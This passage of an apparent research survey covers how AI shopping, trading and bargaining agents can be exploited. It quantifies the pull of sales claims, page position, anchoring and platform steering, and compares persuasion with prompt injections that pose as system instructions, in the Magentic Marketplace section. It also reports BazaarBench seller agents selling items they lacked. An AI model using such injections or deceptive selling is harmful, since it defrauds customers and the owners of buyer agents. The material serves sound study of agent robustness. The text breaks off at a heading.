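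The models rarely showed this pattern, even though each choice was independent of the others, as it would be with separate copies. The team found 11 clear violations in 600 statistical tests, all in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

Newer models are also mostly consistent when the options are described with numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. When a model's choices on two pairs from a set of three portfolios implied a choice on the third pair, 11 of the models made the implied choice at least 95 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86 percent of the time.

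Models' moral choices contained more cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of short moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12. The model followed its ranking at least nine times in ten on every comparison in only eight cases. Goldstein's argument requires this kind of spread, but a seller can't easily make money from a model's moral dilemmas.

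A model's purchases can also show how much a money pump might take from it. Suppose an agent buys five jars of coffee for $10 on Monday, when five jars of tea cost $5. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys five jars of tea for $10. It has spent $20, but could have bought the same ten jars for $10 by buying the tea on Monday and the coffee on Tuesday. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes indices that add up such losses. An index of zero means the purchases are consistent with some stable preference.

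He also cites an early test in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3 percent on average was enough to remove the contradictions in its choices. But the test used few budgets, and a later study he cites found that giving models expert roles made their choices much less consistent.

### What more reasoning changes

Expected-utility theory requires more than the absence of cycles. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested four of its axioms:

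- **Completeness:** the model can compare any two options. The researchers swapped the order of the options and checked that the choice stayed the same.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences contain no cycles.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers $30 to $20 and $20 to $10, some gamble between $30 and $10 is worth exactly $20 to it. As the chance of $30 rises, its choice should switch from the sure $20 to the gamble only once.
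- **Independence:** adding the same extra possibility to both options doesn't reverse its choice. If it prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67 percent chance of $30 to a 67 percent chance of $20 when it gets $10 otherwise in both cases.

In several model families, models obeyed the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning also made them respond properly to the size of the payoffs. Some models were about as likely to take a bad gamble as a good one when they answered without reasoning. The small model Qwen3-4B, when it reasoned first, switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average.

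The same model still gave prices that a trader could exploit. For ordinary goods such as a mug or a notebook, it would pay $7.89 on average to buy an item but accept $5.17 to sell it. At these prices, a trader could buy an item from one copy, sell it to another, and make $2.72 each time. People usually do the opposite and ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. All the models that Tak and colleagues tested on these questions gave higher prices for buying than for selling, so the direction of the error carried over between them. But the prices were hypothetical, the models were small, and the gap might shrink if both prices appeared in one agent's conversation.

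### Risk preferences by model family

A model can have perfectly consistent preferences that still differ from its owner's. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each of their 12 models avoided risk. They scored a portfolio as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. An investor with β = 0 cares only about the expected return.

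| Developer | Model | Risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 |
| Google | Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 |
| Google | Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 0.004 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.007 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 |
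| Meta | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 |

All the models were risk averse, but the highest estimate of risk aversion was nearly four times the lowest. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and another has an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30. The smaller Qwen model would score them at 5.6 and 6.9 and usually choose the riskier one, while Ministral would score them at 4.4 and −1.4 and choose the safer one.

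A model's developer is a poor predictor of these preferences. The two Llama models differ by a factor of nearly two, as do Google's two Gemma models and OpenAI's two models. Someone selling an overpriced safe investment could therefore make the same offer to every copy of Ministral, but would have to test it again on a different model, even one from the same company. The offer exploits the agent only if the agent pays more for safety than its owner would want.

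The odds of choosing one portfolio over another also changed when the researchers added a third that was clearly worse than both. They scored the effect as 2/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the factor by which the odds changed. The averages ranged from 0.92 for the smaller Llama model, a change in the odds of about 17 percent, to 0.12 for Gemma 4, a change by a factor of about 15. The order of preference usually stayed the same, so the added option mattered mainly when the original two were nearly equal in value.

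These models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning. In the tests by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was close to risk neutral when it reasoned first, so the differences in the table may not hold for agents that reason before answering. Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a Llama model to a chosen level of risk aversion, so an owner may be able to set the level they want.

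### Money pumps with real stakes

There is very little direct evidence that anyone has run a money pump on an agent with real money. Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who found that language models' incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences are directly exploitable. The tests above show that some models give exploitable answers, but no agent in them lost its owner's money. A pump that takes small fees from many owners would be hard to notice, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

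*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a fleet of 3,505 agents running Qwen3-235B that traded real cryptocurrency for their users over 21 days, in a market with 12 tokens. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. The study didn't test whether anyone could money-pump them, and any losses could have come simply from bad trading.

A version of the same model was among the 15 in the Dutch-book study, so its stated probabilities probably contain contradictions too. But an agent that trades at market prices doesn't offer bets at its own probabilities, so a bettor can't use these contradictions directly and would have to find contradictions in the trades the agent accepts.

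## Choice experiments with shopping and bargaining agents

A seller of ordinary goods can profit if an agent picks his product when an equally good one costs less, even if the agent doesn't accept contradictory bets or a cycle of swaps. Experiments with shopping agents test whether sales claims, page position and bargaining tactics can cause this, and how much they are worth in money.

### Putting a price on a claim

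Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on seven language models. In each trial, they gave a model two product cards with the same rating and specifications and asked it to recommend one to a customer. One card usually ended with an extra sentence, such as a claim that the product was a best-seller. They first priced both products the same, then raised the price of the one with the claim in steps, up to 26 percent above the other.

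The researchers estimated the price-equivalent as the premium at which the model's choices split evenly. If the model picks the product with the claim 60 percent of the time at a 12 percent premium and 40 percent of the time at an 18 percent premium, a straight line between those points gives a price-equivalent of 15 percent. The researchers varied which product carried the claim and which card came first, so neither could distort the result.

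The main example was a claim that a product was the company's best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with this claim in all 144 trials. The claim had the same effect as a 12.9 percent price difference, or about $17 on a $130 pair.

Each trial was a separate query, so the best-seller claim in effect worked on all 144 of 144 copies. By contrast, many of the successful prompt injections in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. But the best-seller claim becomes less reliable as the seller raises the price.

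Choice rates at equal prices are a poor guide to a claim's price-equivalent. Six of the sentences won at least 95 percent of GPT-4o's choices, yet their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6 percent, for a statement that only a few items were left (which won 95 percent), to 21.4 percent. Saying that nine in ten buyers keep the product, when the rival's card said that one in ten returns it, had a higher price-equivalent of 22.3 percent, though it won only 72 percent of choices.

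The details of a claim also mattered. Calling the headphones popular was worth 0.7 percent, and mentioning 1,000 customers was worth 1.3 percent, but calling them the number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4 percent. A recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6 percent on a coffee machine, while one from audio experts was worth only 1.9 percent on headphones. Most other claims had similar values on the two products, so a seller could probably use the same kinds of claim on both.

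Sellers can also use their own copy of the model to find the best claim. For each of five pairs of headphones, the researchers tested nine sentences on GPT-4o, picked the one with the highest price-equivalent and measured it again in new trials. The chosen sentences had an average price-equivalent of 22 percent, compared with 9 percent for all nine. For all five pairs, the chosen sentence was a recommendation from experts.

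### The same claim on other models

At equal prices, the best-seller claim transferred well. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Amazon's Nova Micro chose the product with the claim almost every time, as GPT-4o did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 71 percent of the time. The models differed more when that product cost more than its rival. The claim offset a price premium of 13.4 percent on Llama, 10.4 percent on GPT-4o mini, 9.8 percent on Haiku and 1.8 percent on Sonnet, while Nova Micro still favoured the product at more than double its rival's price. A seller that made the claim and charged 5 percent more than its rival would therefore win most choices from five of these six models, but fewer than half from Sonnet.

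Expert recommendations transferred less well. They were worth 19.8 percent on GPT-4o, 14.0 percent on Llama and 8.4 percent on GPT-4o mini, but only 4.0 percent on Haiku, 1.9 percent on Nova Micro and 1.6 percent on Sonnet. The statement about buyers keeping the product was worth 22.3 percent on GPT-4o, 1.6 percent on GPT-4o mini and nothing on Llama. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shows that even two models from the same developer can differ greatly.

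The same text can also help a seller with one model and hurt him with another. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with only a few items left 95 percent of the time, and Sonnet 19 percent.

The researchers also tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. On Jev, the claim of 10,000 customers was worth 2.0 percent, the claim of 100,000 was worth 15.4 percent, and expert recommendations were worth 1.5 percent.

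A price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive a model is to price, so the researchers offered each model two identical products without any claims, one of them 10 percent more expensive. GPT-4o and Sonnet each chose the more expensive one about 1 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B almost never did. Haiku chose it 18 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 35 percent and Nova Micro 44 percent. Because Nova Micro barely responds to price, its very large price-equivalents are a poor measure of how much the claims influence it.

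Buecheler and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low price-equivalent for expert recommendations to its strong response to price. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o responds to price just as strongly when there are no claims, yet its price-equivalent is 12 times Sonnet's. The claim itself also seems to have less effect on Sonnet, which chose the recommended product only 75 percent of the time at equal prices, while GPT-4o always chose it.

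Correcting for price sensitivity is hard because a claim can change it. Each extra percentage point of price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1 without a claim, but only by about 0.3 with the strong best-seller claim.

A claim's value can also vary widely between products. The expert recommendation was worth 1.6 percent on Sonnet over all six pairs of headphones together, but its value for individual pairs ranged from zero to more than 26 percent. A seller who tests a claim on his own product may find that it works very well despite a low average.

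Allouah and colleagues tested whether whole product descriptions transfer between models. They gave GPT-4.1 the purchases that AI shoppers had made on a mock shopping site and asked it to improve one product's title without inventing features. A new title for a mouse pad, based on GPT-4.1's own purchases, raised the product's share by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the shopper. The gain was 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the Gemini gain could have been chance. The new titles had no significant effect in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and shopping model, so the mouse pad's gain with GPT-4.1 was unusually large.

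### Position on the page

The mock site is part of a testing system called ACES, which shows an agent eight products in two rows of four. Allouah and colleagues randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges, then estimated the effect of each. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. With Claude, a seller whose product moved up from the second row could raise its price by 113 percent without losing sales. The figure was 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini.

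The models differed on columns. Claude chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Placing it in the top left corner brought only half that increase. Gemini favoured the third column most and the second column least. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini favoured the third. Sellers therefore have no single best position to buy if shoppers use different models. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again found that position effects differed between models.

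Position was worth much less in the trials with two cards. The first card's advantage was worth 1.0 percent of the price on GPT-4o, 1.2 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 percent on GPT-4o mini. One likely reason is that the two products differed only in price, which made the cheaper one an obvious choice. The eight products on the mock site also differed in brand, rating and number of reviews, so the better deal was harder to identify.

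Position bias can also make a model look more resistant to sales claims than it is. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first card about 97 percent of the time. Each claim appeared on the first card in half the trials, so for most claims the model chose the product with the claim about half the time, as it would if the claims had no effect. Buecheler and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.1 8B out of their comparisons between models.

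Sellers usually can't choose their position freely, though they can often pay for a better one. On the mock site, adding a "sponsored" label to a product in the same position reduced its share of choices from 10 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, depending on the model. A badge showing that the site itself had picked the product raised its share from 10 percent to 24 percent with Claude, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini.

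### When the model changes

During the ACES study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of being chosen by about 7 percent with the preview version but raised them by about 80 percent with its successor. Although the products were the same, one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and different brands of office lamp and toilet paper became the most popular.

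A model's preferences can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues repeated their tests after about seven weeks and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had become more biased towards the top row. Buecheler and colleagues used GPT-4o under a name that OpenAI can point to a new version at any time, so their figures might not hold for later users of that name.

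Newer versions of a model don't always choose better. In one ACES test, eight products were identical except that one was 1 percent cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one 64 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.5 percent for Sonnet 4. When one product instead had a slightly higher rating, the failure rate fell from 57 percent for Sonnet 3.5 to 7 percent for Sonnet 3.7, then rose to 29 percent for Sonnet 4.

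A preference exploit that works on every copy today may therefore stop working on all of them after an update, or even make them less likely to choose the product. However, retesting takes a seller little effort. Buecheler and colleagues needed 1,152 short queries to measure the effect of one claim on one model across six pairs of products and eight prices. A seller with one product would need fewer, and could use the result against every copy that had received the update.

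### Larger price gaps

Models make fewer mistakes when the mistakes cost more. In the ACES test, GPT-4o missed a 1 percent discount 26 percent of the time but a 10 percent discount only 7 percent of the time. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 9 percent and 1 percent.

Whether this limits the owner's loss depends on how quickly the mistakes become rarer. The average loss is the price gap multiplied by how often the agent picks the more expensive product. This table shows the average loss, as a percentage of the lower price, for the trials with two identical products and no claims.

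| Model | 5% gap | 10% gap | 30% gap | 80% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 16.8 |
| Nova Micro | 1.9 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 35.2 |

GPT-4o and Haiku avoid the expensive product once the price gap is large, so a seller who charges too much gets nothing. GPT-4o mini and Nova Micro still choose it often enough that the average loss keeps growing as the gap widens, so high stakes do little to protect these two models, at least when they have to choose one of the two products.

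A claim raises the limit on the customer's loss but doesn't remove that limit. Suppose GPT-4o's chance of accepting a premium follows a logistic curve that crosses 50 percent at a premium of 12.9 percent and has the slope measured for the strong best-seller claim. The customer's average loss is then largest when the seller charges about 10 percent extra. GPT-4o would accept this about 70 percent of the time, for an average loss of about 7 percent, or $9 on a $130 pair of headphones. This estimate counts the whole premium as a loss, although the claim may contain useful information that justifies part of it.

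### Different wording and different instructions

Customers with copies of the same model will word their requests differently. Buecheler and colleagues tried four wordings of the same shopping task on GPT-4o, and the strong best-seller claim was worth a price premium of 12.0, 17.7, 10.2 and 16.7 percent. A seller charging 11 percent extra would win most choices under three wordings and lose most under the other. The order of the four popularity claims never changed, so a seller can tell which is strongest even if he can't be sure of its exact value.

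The rest of the product text matters too. A model rewrote one description, which contained a best-seller claim and a low-stock claim, in 12 ways that kept the facts the same. The price-equivalent ranged from 2.3 to 8.0 percent across the rewrites. Jev was also sensitive to format. The strong best-seller claim was worth 2.0 percent when the cards arrived as ordinary text and 10.8 percent when they arrived as structured data, so copies of the same model could overpay by different amounts in different scaffolds.

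Instructions about what to value can have a larger effect. In ACES, telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly change position bias in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only partly reduced it in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Also telling it to prioritise price made Claude and Gemini more than three times as sensitive to price, and GPT-4.1 almost six times. The site's own badge became much less influential, though some position bias remained.

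Such an instruction can reduce an owner's losses even if the cue still attracts the agent as strongly as before. If an agent would pay a 65 percent premium for a product with the cue, making it six times as sensitive to price reduces that premium to about 9 percent. An owner who wants the best product rather than the cheapest would have to accept a different kind of mistake, because the agent may now reject a better product over its price.

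### Reasoning and bargaining

Agents may also haggle with a seller. A seller may open with a very high price as an anchor, a starting point meant to pull the final price up. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated bargaining over 161 items from a Craigslist dataset. One model played the seller and another the buyer, each with a target price. In some runs, the researchers told the seller to open above its target.

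In one example, the seller wanted $2,550 for an apartment and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. With GPT-4o on both sides, they settled on $2,150 without the tactic. When the seller used it and opened at $2,750, they settled on $2,450.

The tactic raised the final price for all four models that bargained against themselves: GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The average increase ranged from 27 to 44 percent of the gap between the two target prices. The tactic therefore transfers, but these figures don't show which model is the weakest buyer, because the sellers differed too.

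To test whether reasoning helps buyers, the researchers kept the seller the same and compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also tried warning the buyer about the tactic. The table gives the average price increase as a percentage of the gap between the target prices, converted from the study's utility scores.

| Buyer | Reasoning model | Not warned | Warned |
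|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 27 | 22 |
| o1 | Yes | 28 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 | No | 29 | 14 |
| QwQ | Yes | 18 | 0 |

QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, resisted the anchor better than Qwen2.5 did, with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 resisted it better than GPT-4o only when warned, although o1 was the stronger bargainer and got lower prices in every condition. Owners can add a warning to an agent's instructions with almost no effort, so sellers may find that anchoring works much better on some customers' copies than on others.

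The buyer's report may not reveal the loss. Takenami and colleagues examined 50 negotiations between copies of GPT-4o. In 32 of them, the buyer reported higher satisfaction when the seller had used the anchor, even though prices were higher. The researchers suggest that the buyer treated a discount from the inflated opening price as a success.

Reasoning can make other kinds of influence stronger. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents shop in a simulated online grocery store through its graphical interface. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning either switched off or set high. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories, for 21,600 choices in total. Some agents saw a default option, others saw a nudge based on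 social influence, and a control group saw neither.

Both nudges changed what the agents bought. On average, reasoning weakened the effect of defaults, mostly in each developer's larger model, but strengthened the effect of social influence, mostly in the smaller one. Turning up the reasoning on a fleet of small agents might therefore do little to protect them against defaults and make them easier to influence with claims about popularity.

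This may be because an agent comparing products can cite popularity as a reason to choose one, but not the fact that a product is the default. The models in the price-equivalent trials had to answer with a single word. If the same pattern holds there, best-seller claims could have a larger effect on some agents that reason before answering than those trials measured.

### From two cards to a live shop

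A forced choice between two cards shows whether a claim causes a change in behaviour, because everything else is the same or balanced. It can also be repeated thousands of times to compare claims and see how consistently copies respond.

In a live shop, an agent might filter products by price or rating before it reads any descriptions, so the claim would have no effect on products that fail the filter. The agent might also check the claim elsewhere, find a cheaper seller or buy nothing. The ACES agent chooses among more than two cards, but its task still leaves out much of ordinary shopping. In Allouah and colleagues' design, the agent chooses from one screenshot without scrolling, opening product pages or reading individual reviews, and it knows nothing about the customer's past purchases.

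The 12.9 percent price-equivalent of a best-seller claim applies when the rival product has no such claim. If both products carry the claim, neither seller should gain an advantage from it, and agents will probably choose the cheaper product again.

Cues still work in more realistic settings. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes ABxLab, which varies prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop, and reports that agents' choices shift substantially and predictably. The grocery store experiment also required agents to navigate a site. But neither experiment measured the price-equivalent of a claim in a live shop. Real products are rarely as similar as the pairs on the cards, and a claim could be worth less when one product is clearly better, or more when the differences are hard to compare.

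## Simulated markets that face both kinds of exploit

The injection contests and the shopping experiments used different tasks and measures of success, so it's hard to tell from them which kind of exploit does more damage to the same model. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in one simulated market, where AI agents represented businesses and customers. They counted the payments a dishonest business received with each kind.

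### A market with agents on both sides

Each customer wants between one and three items, such as particular dishes, from a business that also has certain amenities, such as parking. The customer's agent searches a directory, questions businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one of them. The researchers built one market of Mexican restaurants and another of contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. They score a purchase as

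U = V × F − P

where V is what the order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set V to twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who pays $10 for it gains $10, while one who pays $10 at a restaurant without the required parking loses $10.

The researchers tested manipulation by giving a business six possible descriptions of itself. One was honest, for comparison. Three used persuasion, one with fake awards, one with fake reviews and popularity figures, and one with false warnings about rivals. The other two were prompt injections. The weaker posed as a system instruction to choose the business, and the stronger added a made-up emergency and scandals about competitors.

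These descriptions don't match the two classes of exploit exactly. The persuasive claims were false, so they worked partly as lies. The stronger injection also contained lies, and an agent that avoided the slandered rivals may have believed those lies rather than obeyed the instruction.

### Persuasion and injection on the same model

The customers' agents could make up to three payments in each run. This table shows how far each kind of manipulation diverted them.

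| Customer's model | Persuasion | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted up to 47% in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Some increase | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear increase from fake awards and popularity | Diverted all payments |
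| Qwen3-4B | Clear increase from fake awards and popularity | Diverted all payments |

The figure for Gemini is based on the assumption that the agents made all three payments. Honest restaurants received 1.6 of them on average. A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, rarely managed to pay anyone, so its results provide little evidence about manipulation.

The published accounts of the study disagree on some details. Microsoft Research's blog post *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) names Sonnet 4, not the paper's Sonnet 4.5, as the model that resisted every attack, and one of its captions describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini. The post also reports that injection took all the payments from the three weakest models, while the paper says it "often" did.

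Persuasion did not clearly beat injection on any model. On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, persuasion increased payments to the attacker, but injection left the attacker's rivals with nothing, so persuasion can't have earned the attacker more than injection did. On Gemini, the strong injection worked, while persuasion had little effect.

The gap could be wider when measured in money than in number of payments. The price-equivalent experiments showed that a sales claim wins fewer choices as the seller raises his price, but an agent that has stopped comparing businesses might accept a much higher price. Bansal and colleagues don't report a test of this. If the attacker's meal is as good and as cheap as everyone else's, the customer loses nothing when a payment is diverted, although a rival loses a sale.

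Every model faced the same strategies, so the results are also evidence about transfer. Both kinds of manipulation worked on the same three models, and neither had much effect on Sonnet 4.5 or, if the paper is right, GPT-4.1. Whether an exploit carried over therefore depended more on the target model than on the kind of exploit, with Gemini as the main exception.

### Taking the first offer

Another weakness affected both strong and weak models. Customers' agents usually paid for the first proposal they received instead of waiting to compare it with others. The table shows Microsoft Research's figures for the percentage of choices that went to each proposal, in order of arrival.

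| Customer's model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 had the weakest bias, a 4.5-fold advantage in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent.

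The ratios are rough because each seems to rest on only 15 choices. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which fits three choices in each of five runs. Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 14 means 14 choices against one, and switching one of those 14 would have roughly halved it. The preference for the first proposal is much too strong to be chance, but GPT-4o's true rate could be as low as about 82 percent.

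First-proposal bias is a preference exploit, because the agent is still trying to buy what its owner wants. A seller only has to answer quickly to use it. He doesn't have to find a weakness, write any special text or practise on his own copy of the agent, and a filter that looks for hostile text has nothing to catch. The effects of expert recommendations and other sales claims varied widely between models, but first-proposal bias appeared in every model that bought anything, so preference exploits can carry over as well as input-handling ones.

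An exploit that anyone can use without effort may not stay profitable. Only one seller can be first, and Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to compete on speed instead of quality or price. A seller that already has the fastest system would benefit, but the others would spend money on speed just to keep up.

It's also unclear how much taking the first proposal harms customers. It does so only when a later proposal is better, and in a related test of position in the search results, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical when the researchers varied the order of proposals, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. Customers did worse when agents received 100 search results instead of three, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that poor early proposals were part of the reason. But total customer benefit fell by only 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, which always took the first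 proposal in the table, compared with 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, so something else must have caused most of Sonnet's decline.

The timing of offers seems to matter more than their order on a page. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini showed almost no preference for businesses listed first in the search results. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models a choice of hotels shown side by side and counted a model as locked to a position if it chose the first-listed option more than 85 percent or less than 15 percent of the time. Only five models, all small or older, were locked. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels themselves, though some still leaned towards one position.

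A scaffold that withholds payment until several proposals have arrived might therefore remove much of the bias without changing the weights. Retraining may help too. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an agent selling an item negotiated only with the buyer whose opening bid was slightly higher than the rest, and captured 1.5 percent of the possible gain. After training, it tested all three buyers and captured 84.7 percent.

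Newer models also haggle over a supplier's opening price. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) reports negotiation scores from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7, where accepting the opening price would score 0.50. But haggling with one supplier is different from waiting for another, and these models reached a deal in at least 96 percent of the negotiations they concluded with honest suppliers.

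### When the platform also exploits the agent

A platform can also exploit agents' preferences, because it decides which products they see first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* models a market where the platform and its sellers both learn to exploit these preferences without communicating.

The model has six sellers, and the better products are also better value. The platform can rank products by quality, by sellers' bids for placement, or by a mixture of the two, and it can award badges. Sellers choose their bids and how aggressively to optimise their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, but the shopping agent is a fixed formula, not a language model. Its biases are assumptions based on earlier experiments. The top position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price change the score by only about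 0.15.

Consumer surplus in this model is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, customers lose 19.7 percentage points more than the 17.4 percent they would lose if the two effects added up. When the platform ranks by quality, the sellers' efforts help customers, because better sellers earn more per sale and can put more work into their descriptions. When it ranks entirely by bids, poor sellers can buy the top positions, where a persuasive description has the most effect. Sellers' efforts still helped customers when bids had a two-thirds weight in the ranking, so most of the danger comes from leaving quality out of the ranking entirely.

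With an agent that considers only quality and price, the extra harm falls from 19.7 points to 0.7. But customers in this model can do worse with such an agent. With the stated weights and no biases, it would choose almost at random, so each product would get 16 or 17 percent of sales and the average customer surplus would be about 0.14, below the 0.191 customers get when everyone exploits the biased agent. The biased agent does well in the fair market mainly because it follows an honest ranking.

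In the model, relying on a ranking can help customers until the platform starts selling positions. The 37 percent loss isn't an estimate for real agents, many of which give much more weight to price.

### Steering newer models

The models in Microsoft's market date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun on 2026 models. The nearest substitute is *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), a test of platform steering. It gave agents tasks with exactly one best product in nine simulated marketplaces. Each marketplace had a neutral version and one that used eight common sales practices, including sponsored placement, biased rankings and fees that appear late. The second version contained no prompt injections or false facts about the products.

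Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6 percent of the time in the neutral version and 17.3 percent of the time in the other version. Every family's rate fell, by 37 to 79 percentage points, so this kind of preference exploit also carries over widely. The score doesn't measure how much money customers lost, because buying a product almost as good as the best one counts as a failure.

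Prominence affected both whether agents looked at a product and how they judged it. When the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top, agents viewed it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from zero.

Newer models and more reasoning helped. On 20 shopping tasks with all eight practices in use, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 51.7 percent of the time with little reasoning and 90 percent of the time with more reasoning. But in a shop with 2,112 products, even GPT-5.6 Sol with more reasoning never bought the best one. In all 50 runs, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought something acceptable, much as the agents in Microsoft's market took the first acceptable proposal.

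A different scaffold largely fixed this. Li and colleagues had the agent write down the customer's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool for checking whether it had searched enough. With the same weights, its success rate in the large shop rose from zero to 80 percent. Similar advice in the instructions, without the tool or the written requirements, raised it only to 13.3 percent. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with different scaffolds could therefore differ greatly in how easily a platform can steer them.

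### False claims in newer markets

Other simulations test newer models against sellers who make false claims, like the fake awards in Microsoft's market. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), some of the 12 sellers in a used-car market advertise poor cars as good ones. When three sellers were dishonest, they earned less than 5 percent of revenue with each of the three buyer models. When nine were dishonest, they earned between 10 and 17 percent, far below their three-quarters share of the sellers. Buyers could see sellers' ratings but didn't use them consistently.

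Lying was more profitable in *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated second-hand market where most of the other traders ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4 percent of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33.4 percent, and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. Most of the increase came from selling items the agents never had. A buyer with better judgement may still fall for this, because buyers could not inspect a shipped item before confirming the deal.

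## Reports from deployed systems

Deployed products, unlike these simulations, have real customers who can lose money, but outsiders rarely learn how many of them an exploit reached or how much they lost. Field reports are therefore better evidence of how long exploits last and who repairs them than of how often they succeed.

### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

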